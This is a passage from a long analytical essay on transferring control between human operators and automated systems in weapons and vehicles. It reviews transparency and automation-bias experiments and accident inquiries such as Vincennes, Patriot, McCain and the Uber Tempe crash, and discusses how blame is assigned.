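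These figures are invented, and the driving experiments can't supply real ones because no driver had to switch from one scene to another. A navy could measure them with its own crews by varying the number of vehicles, introducing machine errors and counting how many the operators miss. Some of the requests for help should arrive together, because vehicles in the same fog or under the same jamming are likely to need help at the same time.

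An operator may have formal authority over firing decisions for eight vehicles while paying attention to only one. After a mistaken approval, investigators would need to know which vehicle was on the screen, how many requests were waiting and when the operator had last looked at the vehicle that fired. They should also ask who decided that one person could supervise eight vehicles, and on what evidence.

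### From drivers to weapon operators

Like drivers, weapon operators will probably respond faster when they have less time, and the slowest will probably need much longer than average. But a navy can't use the number of seconds drivers need to decide how long its operators should have.

One reason is that a driver's first input is usually only the start of the takeover. A driver who turns the wheel too far can correct it a moment later. But when B granted permission to fire, B made the whole decision in one input, with little chance to undo it. Researchers testing weapon operators should therefore measure how long people take to reach a correct answer, including a correct refusal, as well as how long they take to answer.

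Operators also have less information than drivers, who can look out of the window if they doubt the car. B could see only what the vessel sent, so a badly aimed camera or a delayed image could mislead both of them. B could ask for another view, but that would take up part of the ninety seconds.

Drivers also recognize a crashed car and know to avoid it, but an operator may never have seen a particular kind of boat, and an enemy may disguise an armed boat as a fishing boat. Azimi and colleagues cite research in which drivers were worse at noticing hidden hazards in time than obvious ones, and crashed more often when the hazards were hidden. A driver who is unsure can usually slow down, but an operator may have no safe choice if firing could kill fishermen and waiting could let an attacker through.

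The volunteers in the driving experiments also had the advantage of knowing that a request would come soon. In Delft, it came within a minute of the automation starting. A sailor may watch a console for four hours without receiving a request, so the out-of-the-loop effect could be much stronger at sea. However, armed forces can train operators for months, while the Delft drivers had a ten-minute practice drive. Only tests with trained crews on full-length watches would show which difference matters more.

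If such tests showed that most operators need three minutes to notice that a boat with a dead radio might be in distress, a ninety-second deadline would make the mistake likely, and whoever set the deadline would have to explain it. The vessel could also have requested permission as soon as it classified the boat as hostile. The request would then have gone to A, who had been on watch since the patrol began and would have had nine more minutes to decide.

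## Experiments on showing operators what the machine has already decided

Extra time would have helped operator B only if the screen had also shown something useful. The vessel's reason for ruling out distress was in a log that nobody opened. Researchers have tested ways of showing people what a machine has decided and why, mostly in computer tasks in which volunteers chose between uncrewed vehicles. These displays usually help people accept good advice, but it is much less certain that they help people catch bad advice, as B needed to.

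### How an operator can find out

An operator can learn about inherited decisions in several ways:

- A live display shows the machine's conclusions as it works, like the dot that turned red.
- An alert interrupts the operator when something changes, for example when the vessel drops an explanation.
- A briefing at takeover summarises the earlier decisions when control passes.
- Questions let the operator ask for whatever the display leaves out.
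- A log stores the decisions for anyone with time to read them.

Live displays and alerts mostly help someone who is already on watch, as A was. With eleven dots on the radar, an alert for every dropped explanation could also become a nuisance. B arrived after the important decisions and had ninety seconds, which was too little time to search a log. B could have asked a question, but people only think to ask whether a boat is in distress if they already suspect it. Of these methods, only a briefing doesn't depend on B having been there earlier or knowing what to look for.

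### Three levels of transparency

Many of the experiments use a model of transparency that Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, describe its three levels, which match the three parts of situation awareness:

1. What the machine is doing and planning.
2. Why, meaning the reasoning behind the plan.
3. What the machine predicts will happen, usually including how uncertain the prediction is.

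On the patrol vessel, the first level would show that the vessel had classified the boat as hostile and planned to fire. The second would add that the boat was fast, had turned towards the anchorage and had not answered two calls. The third would add the boat's probable arrival time at the anchorage and the uncertainty in that estimate.

A designer could provide all three levels without mentioning that the boat might be in distress. The reasons for calling it hostile would also fit a boat with a dead radio running for shelter, so B could have read them all without considering that possibility. The model covers the machine's current plan well, but it doesn't explicitly require a display to show which explanations the machine rejected.

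### The Army's experiments

Barnes and colleagues summarise several tests of the model. In one, by Mercado and colleagues (2016), volunteers defended a simulated base with uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats. A software agent offered two plans and marked the one it preferred. Each volunteer worked through 24 scenarios, eight at each level of transparency. Other messages during the task supported the agent's preferred plan in 63 per cent of scenarios and the alternative in the rest, so a volunteer who always followed the agent would have been wrong more than a third of the time.

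Performance improved with each level. When the display included the agent's reasons, volunteers accepted fewer bad plans (misuse) and rejected fewer good ones (disuse). The extra information didn't slow them down or increase their workload.

Stowers and colleagues (2016) then tested information about uncertainty separately from predictions. Volunteers who also saw the agent's uncertainties made better choices, and they improved most at rejecting the agent's plan when it was wrong. This is the most encouraging result of the series for B.

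The result did not hold in a different task, in which people worked with a small robot that accompanied an infantry squad. Showing the robot's predictions improved their awareness and trust, but also showing its uncertainty made no difference. Barnes and colleagues conclude that researchers still need to find out where, and in what form, displaying uncertainty helps.

The laboratory also tested how much explanation to give. Operators supervised a convoy with an uncrewed ground vehicle and an aircraft while watching for threats all around their own vehicle. An agent suggested route changes. Short written reasons reduced misuse, but unnecessary detail worsened performance.

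### Accepting good advice and catching bad advice

A larger, more recent experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) had 131 students choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. A program recommended one and was right 75 per cent of the time. The students had up to 25 seconds to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle. Each student did 100 missions with a sparse display and 100 with a full one that showed how the program had calculated each vehicle's scores.

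The program made mistakes when it overlooked something that affected a vehicle, such as rain on its route, or misjudged the size of the effect. On the full display, these mistakes appeared as a missing symbol or a wrong number, which anyone could spot by comparing the display with the map. The table shows the results for the 64 students who saw no information about the program's confidence.

| | Sparse display | Full display |
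|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, as students rated it from 1 to 10 | 4.6 | 4.3 |

In 100 missions, a typical student made about 82 correct choices with the sparse display and 87 with the full one. Almost all of the improvement came from students accepting correct recommendations more often. With the full display, they still accepted about seven of the 25 wrong recommendations, even though it showed the evidence against them. Five more correct choices are a worthwhile gain when the task is to send the better drone, but if the program were recommending targets, accepting those seven recommendations would mean attacking the wrong targets.

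The students had also done 20 practice missions without the program and got 84 per cent right. A recommendation with few reasons therefore seems to have helped them little, although practice may have improved their later scores.

Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often. The Army's first experiment found the opposite, so whether transparency helps people catch errors probably depends on the task and the display. People may also take a detailed explanation as a sign that the advice is sound, and so check it less.

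The other 67 students saw a label on each recommendation showing how confident the program was. The researchers explained beforehand that "highly confident" meant the program was right 90 per cent of the time and "somewhat confident" meant 60 per cent. The students took longer over recommendations labelled "somewhat confident" and rejected 74 per cent of the wrong ones, compared with 64 per cent when the label was "highly confident". But they also rejected more good advice when it was labelled "somewhat confident", and overall they did no better than the students without labels.

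These labels were accurate because the researchers set them, but a weapon's label might not be. Even with accurate labels, students accepted more than a third of the wrong recommendations that carried the higher label, and confident mistakes are the kind human reviewers most need to catch. In an older study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, many rejected any advice that came with low confidence, even when it was correct.

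### Reasons without a recommendation

Perhaps people would examine the reasons more carefully if the machine didn't also recommend an answer. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this with 142 students on a similar task. Each student did 60 missions with recommendations, which were right 82.5 per cent of the time, and 60 without. One group saw no extra information, a second saw the final scores for each vehicle, and a third also saw how the system had calculated them.

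Without recommendations, students correctly judged whether the extra information was accurate on 94 per cent of missions, compared with 93 per cent when they had recommendations. But they chose the right vehicle less often, 85 per cent of the time compared with 89. The extra information clearly improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation, though the difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant.

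Students who saw only the final scores were the slowest, taking 19.9 seconds on average to make a correct decision, compared with 14.2 for students with no extra information and 15.7 for those who saw the calculation. To check a final score, students had to redo the sum themselves, which probably explains the delay. B was in a similar position, because the word "hostile" gave the vessel's conclusion without the steps behind it. Removing the word would probably not have helped much unless B could also see those steps.

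### Where the information appears

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, reviewed 17 experiments published by January 2021, about half of them on military tasks. Only two found that transparency increased workload, although designers often worry that explanations will overload the operator. Of the nine that measured situation awareness, some found an improvement and others found none. Transparency seemed to help more when people had to judge a machine's proposals, or supervise it and step in, than when they only watched. Twelve of the 17 experiments used students or other people without expertise in the task.

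One exception tested licensed operators of nuclear power plants, who are closer to a trained naval crew. When the designers put information about the automation next to the equipment it controlled, the operators responded faster to faults and found the work less demanding. In a later experiment, an agent ran the whole plant's start-up and separate screens showed what it was doing. This time the operators noticed fewer problems in the plant and checked less for themselves. The extra screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant. A vessel's operator could similarly spend the ninety seconds reading about the vessel's reasoning instead of looking at the boat.

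### Automation bias in decisions to kill

Automation bias, or trusting a machine too much, matters most when the machine advises on whether to kill someone. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, tested it with a simulated drone mission. Volunteers saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians and shown for about two-thirds of a second. One image then reappeared without its symbol. The volunteers said which symbol it had carried, heard or read a robot's opinion, and answered again. Then they decided whether to fire a missile, after the researchers had reminded them that a mistake could kill children.

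The robot introduced itself as fallible, and in fact agreed or disagreed at random. The first experiment had 135 participants from a university, and the second had 423 online.

| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72% | 65% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Answer correct after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

When the robot agreed, people almost never changed their answer, and they became more confident in it. A life-sized robot in the room had no more influence than a projected one. In the second experiment, a machine that only displayed text changed people's answers nearly as often as a human-like robot that spoke and gestured.

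Holbrook and colleagues' volunteers committed to an answer before they learned the robot's opinion, yet they still deferred to the robot most of the time. People often suggest answering first as protection against automation bias. The researchers recommend testing a period of deliberation before the advice appears, although their volunteers could already study the image for as long as they liked. B had even less protection, because the screen showed the word "hostile" before B had formed any view of the boat.

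The volunteers' deference to the robot may have been reasonable. The task was hard, nobody told them whether their earlier answers had been right, and those in the second experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. The results show how far people defer when they have no evidence about a machine's reliability, so operators who had practised with a weapon and seen its mistakes might defer less. The robot also gave no reasons for its opinion, so the results don't show whether reasons would have helped. People were less willing to change an answer of "civilian" than an answer of "enemy", which suggests that they were reluctant to kill on the robot's advice.

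People seem more sceptical when a machine gives moral advice. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot understood right and wrong. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following the robot blindly, although people don't always notice what influences them. An operator who would never let a machine decide whether a killing is justified might still accept its classification of a boat as hostile, and the moral decision depends on that classification.

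A machine's influence can also continue after it stops giving advice. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people classified items with the help of a biased program and kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. They even applied the bias to ambiguous items. The task did not involve weapons, but the result suggests that an operator who takes over identification from a machine may go on identifying boats as the machine did, and the log would record the decision as the operator's alone.

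### Five people between an alert and an override

These experiments mostly asked people to judge advice rather than take control. The closest test of what people need during a takeover at sea is very small. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for an uncrewed vessel that has raised an alert and is waiting for a human. An AI model looks at the camera image and either picks one short, cautious manoeuvre from a set that software has already checked or keeps the vessel where it is. It can't change the voyage plan, and a person can override it at once with a joystick. This kind of safe holding action gives an operator time to prepare.

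Five people tried out the control station. None had driven a vessel remotely, and three had never driven a boat. They played captains supervising several ferries from shore. One ferry raised an alert because of a diver's flag on a buoy, a sign that people may be underwater. All five at least partly recognised the problem, took over and reached the dock safely. The researchers asked them to think aloud and interviewed them afterwards, but kept no scores.

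Several of the five participants couldn't tell whether the system was steering or only making suggestions. They were also unsure when it had first detected the flag and what had happened since. A marker on the map showed the time, but they overlooked it because they were looking at the camera view on another screen. They found the AI's written explanation too long to read while acting, and asked for short messages in the camera view. A test with five people and one scenario can't show which layout works best, but it does show that people can miss information they need even when it is on the screen.

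An explanation can also be wrong. In a separate test with still images, the AI model that did best on diver's flags scored only 0.62 out of 1 for understanding them, compared with 0.96 for fires. Several models mistook flags for ordinary buoys. Newer models may do better, but a briefing written by the model that misread the scene will probably repeat the mistake in confident wording.

### What a takeover briefing should contain

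The experiments support some parts of a takeover briefing better than others. The middle column of the table shows what B could have read at minute 40.

| Item | On the patrol vessel | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions made, with reasons | Classified as hostile at minute 31: fast, turned towards the anchorage, no answer to two calls | Tested. People accept more good advice, but don't reliably reject more bad advice |
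| Alternatives dropped | Distress with a dead radio, ruled out at minute 26 because of the turn | Only proposed. Experiments have shown people rival plans, but not rejected explanations |
| Confidence | Somewhat confident, and how often the vessel is right when it reports this | Tested. It changes how closely people check, with no overall gain in the largest test |
| What can still be reversed | Everything until launch; after that, about twenty seconds to divert the missile | Only proposed |
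| Time left | Ninety seconds; without an answer, the vessel holds fire | Partly tested. Driving studies have varied the deadline, but not whether people know what happens when it passes |
| Limits on authority | The vessel may track and select the boat but may not fire without permission | Only proposed, after several of the five testers in the ferry study couldn't tell whether the system was steering or only making suggestions |

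None of these studies tested the list of dropped alternatives, the item that would have helped B most. There is reason to expect it to work, because it gives operators a specific question to check, such as whether a boat in distress might also turn towards an anchorage, without relying on them to think of it. But it could also make operators refuse too often. Almost any attacker could conceivably be a boat in trouble, and an operator who sees that possibility listed every time may hold fire against a real attack or learn to ignore it.

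A navy could test this in a simulator by giving the list to half of its trained operators. Some of the vessel's classifications should be right and some wrong. The navy should count both the mistaken attacks that operators prevent and the real attackers they let through.

The middle column has fewer than a hundred words, which most people can read in about half a minute, leaving B a minute to look at the boat. The dropped alternative should probably come first, since operators are likely to read the first line even if they read nothing else, and the experiments suggest that people need more help to doubt the machine than to agree with it. This order is also untested. Giving B most of the briefing at minute 38, before the countdown started, would be better still, because the request itself could then cover only what had changed since.

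### Displays and records

A display for an operator has to leave out almost everything, because the operator has little time and superfluous detail makes decisions worse. Inquiries need a separate record, which should be as complete as possible because nobody knows beforehand which details will matter. The vessel could discard ten absurd explanations without showing them to B, but investigators would want all ten, with the times and the sensor readings behind each.

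If designers put the whole log on the operator's screen, the operator won't find the important line. If they save only the messages that appeared on the screen, investigators get a summary written for quick reading and can't check its accuracy. In the system on which the Army based its base-defence experiments, operators could compare the agent's plans by measures such as fuel and time, but couldn't see how the agent had worked them out. That comparison may be all an operator needs to choose a plan, but an inquiry would also need the agent's inputs, settings and software version.

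The record should also include exactly what was on the operator's screen, where it appeared and for how long. Investigators still can't assume that the operator took it in. In the ferry study, a recording would have shown the marker with the time of detection in plain view, although the people at the controls had missed it.

A fuller display makes the operator look more responsible for a mistake. After a mistaken attack, an army could point out that the reasons were on the screen and that the officer approved anyway. But students with a full display, who were not under fire, still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations they received. If an army puts a display into service knowing from tests that most trained operators miss a certain kind of error on it, the army should expect its operators to miss that error. The record should therefore also include the test results and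 the name of whoever decided that the display was good enough.

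## Accident investigations in which control was being transferred

Accident investigators have used such records to establish who controlled each function and what each person knew. In the five cases below, control was passing between people and machines shortly before the accident, or people were acting on an identification passed on to them. The inquiries differed widely on who was at fault.

### USS Vincennes (1988)

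On 3 July 1988, while fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system, which tracks many aircraft by radar and guides missiles to them, detected and tracked the airliner. Sailors had to identify it, and the captain, William Rogers, decided whether to fire, so people controlled the use of force throughout.

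The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) compared the crew's memories with the tracking data that Aegis had stored. It could not recover what Rogers and his two closest advisers had done at their own consoles.

| Local time | What Aegis held | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | An aircraft leaves Bandar Abbas, 47 nautical miles away. Vincennes numbers it 4474 | An operator labels it "unknown assumed enemy", as standing orders require for every track from Iran |
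| 10:18 | The frigate USS Sides reports the same aircraft as 4131. The cruiser's computer merges the two tracks and keeps 4131 | One coordinator later recalls noticing the new number |
| 10:20 | A civilian transponder code; 6,160 feet and climbing | An operator reads a military code and reports a possible F-14 fighter |
| 10:21 | 7,000 feet at 29 miles. A British warship reports a friendly strike aircraft, over 100 miles away, as 4474 | An officer jumps up and says "possible" commercial aircraft. Rogers raises a hand |
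| 10:22 | 8,400 feet at 25 miles | An operator opens track 4474 for five seconds: 11,900 feet, 448 knots |
| 10:23 | 12,000 feet at 14 miles | Rogers's air-defence adviser hears repeated reports that the aircraft is descending |
| 10:24 | 12,370 feet at 12 miles, still climbing | Rogers decides to fire |

The mistaken identification probably began with the range gate, a manual setting that limits transponder readings to a certain distance from the ship. The gate didn't follow the airliner, and the operator left it near Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds. A military aircraft on the ground there could have sent the code he attributed to the airliner.

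After he said "F-14", another operator added the label to the large display in the control room. Rear Admiral Anthony Less, who commanded the American task force from another ship, agreed to the engagement but told Vincennes to warn the aircraft first. He had no usable live data link, so he relied on the cruiser's label when he approved the attack, much as operator B relied on the word "hostile".

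According to Cox (2018), in *The Fog of War*, the captain of USS Sides took the aircraft for a harmless airliner but didn't pass this on because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

On Vincennes, the crew acted on mistaken reports from colleagues when the ship's system had the correct data, which is the reverse of automation bias. Rogers's air-defence adviser had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing. He testified that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people", meaning colleagues he knew to be reliable. Rogers had moved him into that post because he was the best air-defence officer on board. A less experienced officer took over the coordinating console, which removed a second check on the reports.

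### The reassigned track number

Rogers later recalled asking what 4474 was doing. Cox, a Navy historian, writes that someone answered that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the friendly jet that now had that number. *The Vicennes incident*, a later paper on the confusion over altitude, treats the mix-up as only one possible explanation.

Some evidence supports this explanation. Two operators remembered the airliner flying at 445 and 450 knots, although it never exceeded 385. But the inquiry's timeline doesn't mention Rogers's question, and he gave his account four years later. The inquiry had other explanations for the altitude reports. The coordinator who made most of them may have confused range with altitude, or unconsciously fitted what he saw to the attack he expected. His own screen would have shown a steady climb, so the reassigned number doesn't easily explain his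 reports, even if it misled Rogers.

The inquiry also concluded that no tracks had been mixed up on the data link, because no two aircraft had shared the number 4131. However, the possible confusion was over 4474, which the inquiry's own timeline shows two aircraft had one after the other. The computer had correctly merged two reports of one aircraft, but the timeline mentions no announcement in the control room that the aircraft's number had changed.

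### Who answered for Flight 655

The inquiry found no negligence by anyone in the US Navy and said that Aegis had worked as designed. But it recommended that the Navy consider adding altitude to the large screens, which didn't show it. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, held Iran mainly responsible for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it.

General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, was more critical of the air-defence adviser for not checking the reports. Crist issued an administrative censure to one officer, whose name is blacked out in the published version. The US Department of Defense withdrew the censure on Crowe's recommendation. Crowe thought the officer's performance wasn't culpable, and that a letter meant to be private could no longer serve its purpose given the publicity. Rogers later received the Legion of Merit, a military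 decoration.

Crowe also argued that the F-14 report had not been critical, because without it the aircraft would still have been an assumed enemy and Rogers would have had to treat it the same way. If so, much of the responsibility moves to whoever wrote the standing order, which Crist said he would correct. I see no finding in the inquiry's opinions against whoever wrote it.

Crowe's argument is open to doubt, though, because a crew that sees an aircraft as unidentified has a reason to keep trying to identify it, while the label "F-14" made it easy to dismiss the suggestion that this was a commercial flight.

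### Patriot batteries in Iraq (2003)

During the invasion of Iraq, American crews operating the Patriot, a ground-based air defence system, shot down two friendly aircraft. On 23 March 2003 a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to Kuwait and killed both crew members. On 2 April another battery's missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet and killed its pilot.

Patriot's software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew therefore believed their battery was under attack. They queried the aircraft's transponder and got no reply, probably because the transponder had failed. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence. In the Hornet's case, the system reported a ballistic missile.

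A British military board of inquiry found that the Tornado had met the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, but that these criteria were too broad because they covered such missiles from all over the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system, and had given them little practice in recognising false alarms. The battery also lacked some of its communications equipment, so the crew had less information about other air traffic. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

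The crew controlled the decision to fire, but the software identified the target using criteria that other people had set long before the war. To hold fire, the crew would have had to risk their lives on the software being wrong, with very little evidence that it was. The investigating board accepted that they had followed the rules of engagement. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot operated too automatically for airspace crowded with friendly aircraft and called for operators to be more involved.

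### The Predator B near Nogales (2006)

US Customs and Border Protection flew a Predator B drone along the Mexican border from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. A pilot normally flew the aircraft from one, while a Border Patrol agent operated its camera from the other. accidents.app's *Aviation Accident Summaries* describes matching levers that could do different things, depending on which console was flying the aircraft. Pushing one lever forward on the pilot's console opened the fuel valve, while the matching lever on the agent's console adjusted the camera.

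On 25 April 2006, the pilot's console locked up and he switched control to the camera console. The checklist required him to match the levers on the two consoles first, but he didn't. The camera console's lever was in the position that shuts off fuel, so the engine stopped as soon as control switched.

The pilot saw that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. He cut the link so that the drone would follow its programmed response to a lost connection, which was to climb and fly a set course until contact resumed. This second transfer of control, from a person to a machine, couldn't work because the programmed response required a running engine. The drone crashed about ten nautical miles from Nogales International Airport without injuring anyone.

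In its *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007), the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, gave the probable cause as the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the absence of a flight instructor. The pilot had only 27 hours on this type of aircraft, and his employer had approved him to fly it only if an instructor was in the ground station. Contributing factors included repeated, unresolved console lockups and inadequate maintenance by the manufacturer.

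In *Human Factors Analysis of Predator B Crash*, Carrigan, Long and colleagues found many underlying errors that the NTSB had not addressed. They traced the crash to a display failure followed by a failed transfer between operators. This seems a fairer description than a skipped checklist alone, because only the checklist prevented a camera setting from becoming an engine command. The designers could have prevented the second console from taking control until its levers matched those on the first.

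### USS John S. McCain (2017)

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the destroyer USS John S. McCain was overtaking the tanker Alnic MC in the busy Singapore Strait. The helmsman controlled both steering and thrust from his console. The captain saw that the helmsman was struggling to do both and ordered a partial transfer, in which another sailor would take over thrust at the console beside him while the helmsman kept control of steering.

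The sailors moved steering to the second console along with thrust without realising it. The helmsman had been holding a little right rudder to stay on course. The rudder returned to the centre when steering moved, and the ship began to drift left. He reported that he had lost steering, but the ship could still be steered from the second console.

The captain ordered the ship to slow down. The controls for the two propeller shafts were not linked, and the sailor who now controlled thrust slowed only one shaft. This turned the ship further left, into the tanker's path. Ten sailors died and 48 were injured.

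*Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC* (NTSB, 2019) criticised the backup manual mode that the crew was using for steering. In this mode, one console could take control from another without anyone having to offer or acknowledge the transfer. Some of the sailors on watch had also come from another ship with a different steering system.

The crew's belief that steering had broken down made recovery harder, because sailors who think so look for a fault or a backup instead of checking whether control has moved to the next console. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reported that the NTSB concluded the crew could still have avoided the collision half a minute before impact.

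The NTSB found that the probable cause was the Navy's lack of effective oversight, which led to insufficient training and inadequate bridge procedures. Singapore's investigators put more weight on the people present. They blamed a series of missteps by the destroyer's crew and insufficient action by the tanker's, according to Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision*.

The Navy charged the destroyer's captain with offences including negligent homicide. He pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty in 2018, as did a chief petty officer responsible for training sailors on the steering system. The Navy had already dismissed the admiral in charge of the Seventh Fleet, to which the ship belonged. It later decided to replace touch-screen throttles on its destroyers with physical ones.

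### The Uber test car in Tempe (2018)

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The software was driving, and Rafaela Vasquez, a safety driver employed by Uber, sat behind the wheel to take over if it made a mistake.

The NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, then classified her variously as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier movements to predict her path, so it kept failing to recognise that she was crossing the road.

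The software determined 1.2 seconds before impact that a collision was imminent. Uber's engineers had added a one-second delay before emergency action to prevent violent braking after false alarms. The car sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Drivers in the takeover experiments needed far more time than that, so the alert was useless as a request to take over.

Vasquez had spent much of the journey looking down, and the NTSB concluded that her phone had distracted her. It also concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing factor, including weak supervision of its drivers and too little protection against complacency. Uber disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving, and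 had recently cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had limited control over an automated system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator can similarly absorb the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. Her examples in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the crash of Air France Flight 447.

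The idea is that blame falls on the nearest person, and that this person had too little control to deserve so much of it. The five accidents support these two claims to different degrees.

| Accident | People nearest to the failure | Main fault, according to the inquiry | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | The captain and console operators | Iran, with no negligence by the US Navy | One censure, later withdrawn |
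| Patriot (Tornado) | The battery crew | Several factors, including classification criteria, training and the aircraft's transponder | The board accepted that the crew had followed the rules |
| Nogales | The pilot | The skipped checklist and the absent instructor | Recommendations to improve the drone's operation |
| McCain | The two sailors at the consoles | The Navy's oversight | Convictions of the captain and a chief petty officer; dismissal of an admiral |
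| Tempe | The safety driver | The driver's distraction, with the company's safety culture contributing | Conviction of the driver; no charges against the company |

The Tempe crash fits Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone best, though not perfectly. Vasquez had a real chance to prevent the death and a clear duty to watch the road, so she was more than a scapegoat. The outcome was unfair because the law treated everyone else so lightly. Engineers and managers had removed several safeguards and relied on one person to stay alert through long hours of monitoring, which people do badly.

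The Nogales crash partly fits this pattern. FlightGlobal reported, based on preliminary information, that operator error had caused it. The NTSB's final account included the lockups and the maintenance, but it still named the pilot first. The first public account of an accident may therefore concentrate blame on the operator more than the full inquiry, which many people will never read.

After the McCain collision, most of the blame went to those responsible for training and supervising the sailors at the consoles, rather than to the sailors themselves. Navies have long held captains accountable for what happens on their ships, which may have protected the sailors. But a captain can also become a crumple zone if the people who bought the console and approved its backup mode don't face similar scrutiny.

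In the Vincennes case, the Department of Defense excused the people nearest to the failure and also cleared the machine. The department had reasons to be lenient, because it had sent the crew into danger and would need other crews to fire in future. But there was also a case for leniency, because Rogers had less than four minutes between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, with a gun battle under way. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests, so it still expected both the equipment and the people to improve.

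Punishment also did not match how much each person could have done to prevent the accident. Rogers's adviser could have checked the altitude on the console in front of him, but he did not receive even a private reprimand. The Patriot crew had far less chance of discovering the mistake. Vasquez had a better chance than the crew did, but she was subject to a civilian criminal code, with no rules of engagement to excuse her. Who gets blamed seems to depend at least as much on which institution is judging as on how close the person was to the machine.

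### Experiments on sharing blame

Experiments can hold the institution constant and vary only who made the mistake. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Awad and colleagues asked people to judge fictional crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine.

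When a human and a machine shared control of a car and only one made a mistake, people mostly blamed that one, whether it was the human or the machine. For example, if the main driver was steering safely and the second driver intervened and caused a crash, the second driver got more of the blame. If the main driver was about to hit a pedestrian and the second failed to intervene, both had made a mistake, and people blamed the machine less than they otherwise would have.

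This was the situation in Tempe, and it is also the situation when an officer approves a machine's mistaken choice of target. Awad and colleagues worried that juries would react too weakly to faults in automated cars, and suggested that national regulation might be needed. A military inquiry could likewise give too little weight to a fault in the classifier once investigators know that an officer approved the target.

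In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Kneer and Christen (2024) adapted Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime and presented it to people in the United States, Japan and Germany. Participants were quite willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans involved. Much of the public apparently blames machines, even though philosophers may think doing so makes no sense.

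This doesn't necessarily contradict the car experiments. The weapon in Kneer and Christen's scenario acted on its own, while the human driver in Awad's had also made a visible mistake. People may excuse a commander who sent out a machine that went wrong, yet blame an officer who had the last chance to stop it. If so, requiring a human to approve an attack could make the public blame the humans more without making the attack more accurate.

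The chain of command can also affect how people assign blame. In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Malle and colleagues described a strike on a terrorist compound that would endanger a child. Military superiors had approved the strike, and either a human drone pilot, an AI program or an autonomous drone then decided whether to launch or cancel it. More than 80 per cent of those willing to judge the machines morally said that the agent should launch. People blamed the human pilot more for cancelling than for launching, while the choice made less difference to how they judged the machines. They seem to have accepted the superiors' approval as a justification more readily for the pilot than for a machine.

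The surveys used short stories in which the facts were settled. Real judges have to work out whether the operator saw a warning or had time to act on it, and victims' families and fellow soldiers may weigh the answers differently from survey volunteers.

### Transfers that leave no report

Accident reports cover only transfers that went badly enough for someone to investigate, so they can show how a transfer failed but not how often such transfers fail or whether a machine does better than a person.

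Crash reports alone cannot show how much a checklist reduces the risk of a crash, because they leave out the console changes that ended safely. Suppose investigators study 20 drone crashes that followed console changes and find that the pilot had skipped the checklist in 18 of them. If there were 10,000 console changes in all and pilots skipped the checklist in 9,000, the crash rate was 0.2 per cent with or without it. If they skipped it in only 1,000, the rate was 1.8 per cent without the checklist and about 0.02 per cent with it, roughly 80 times lower.

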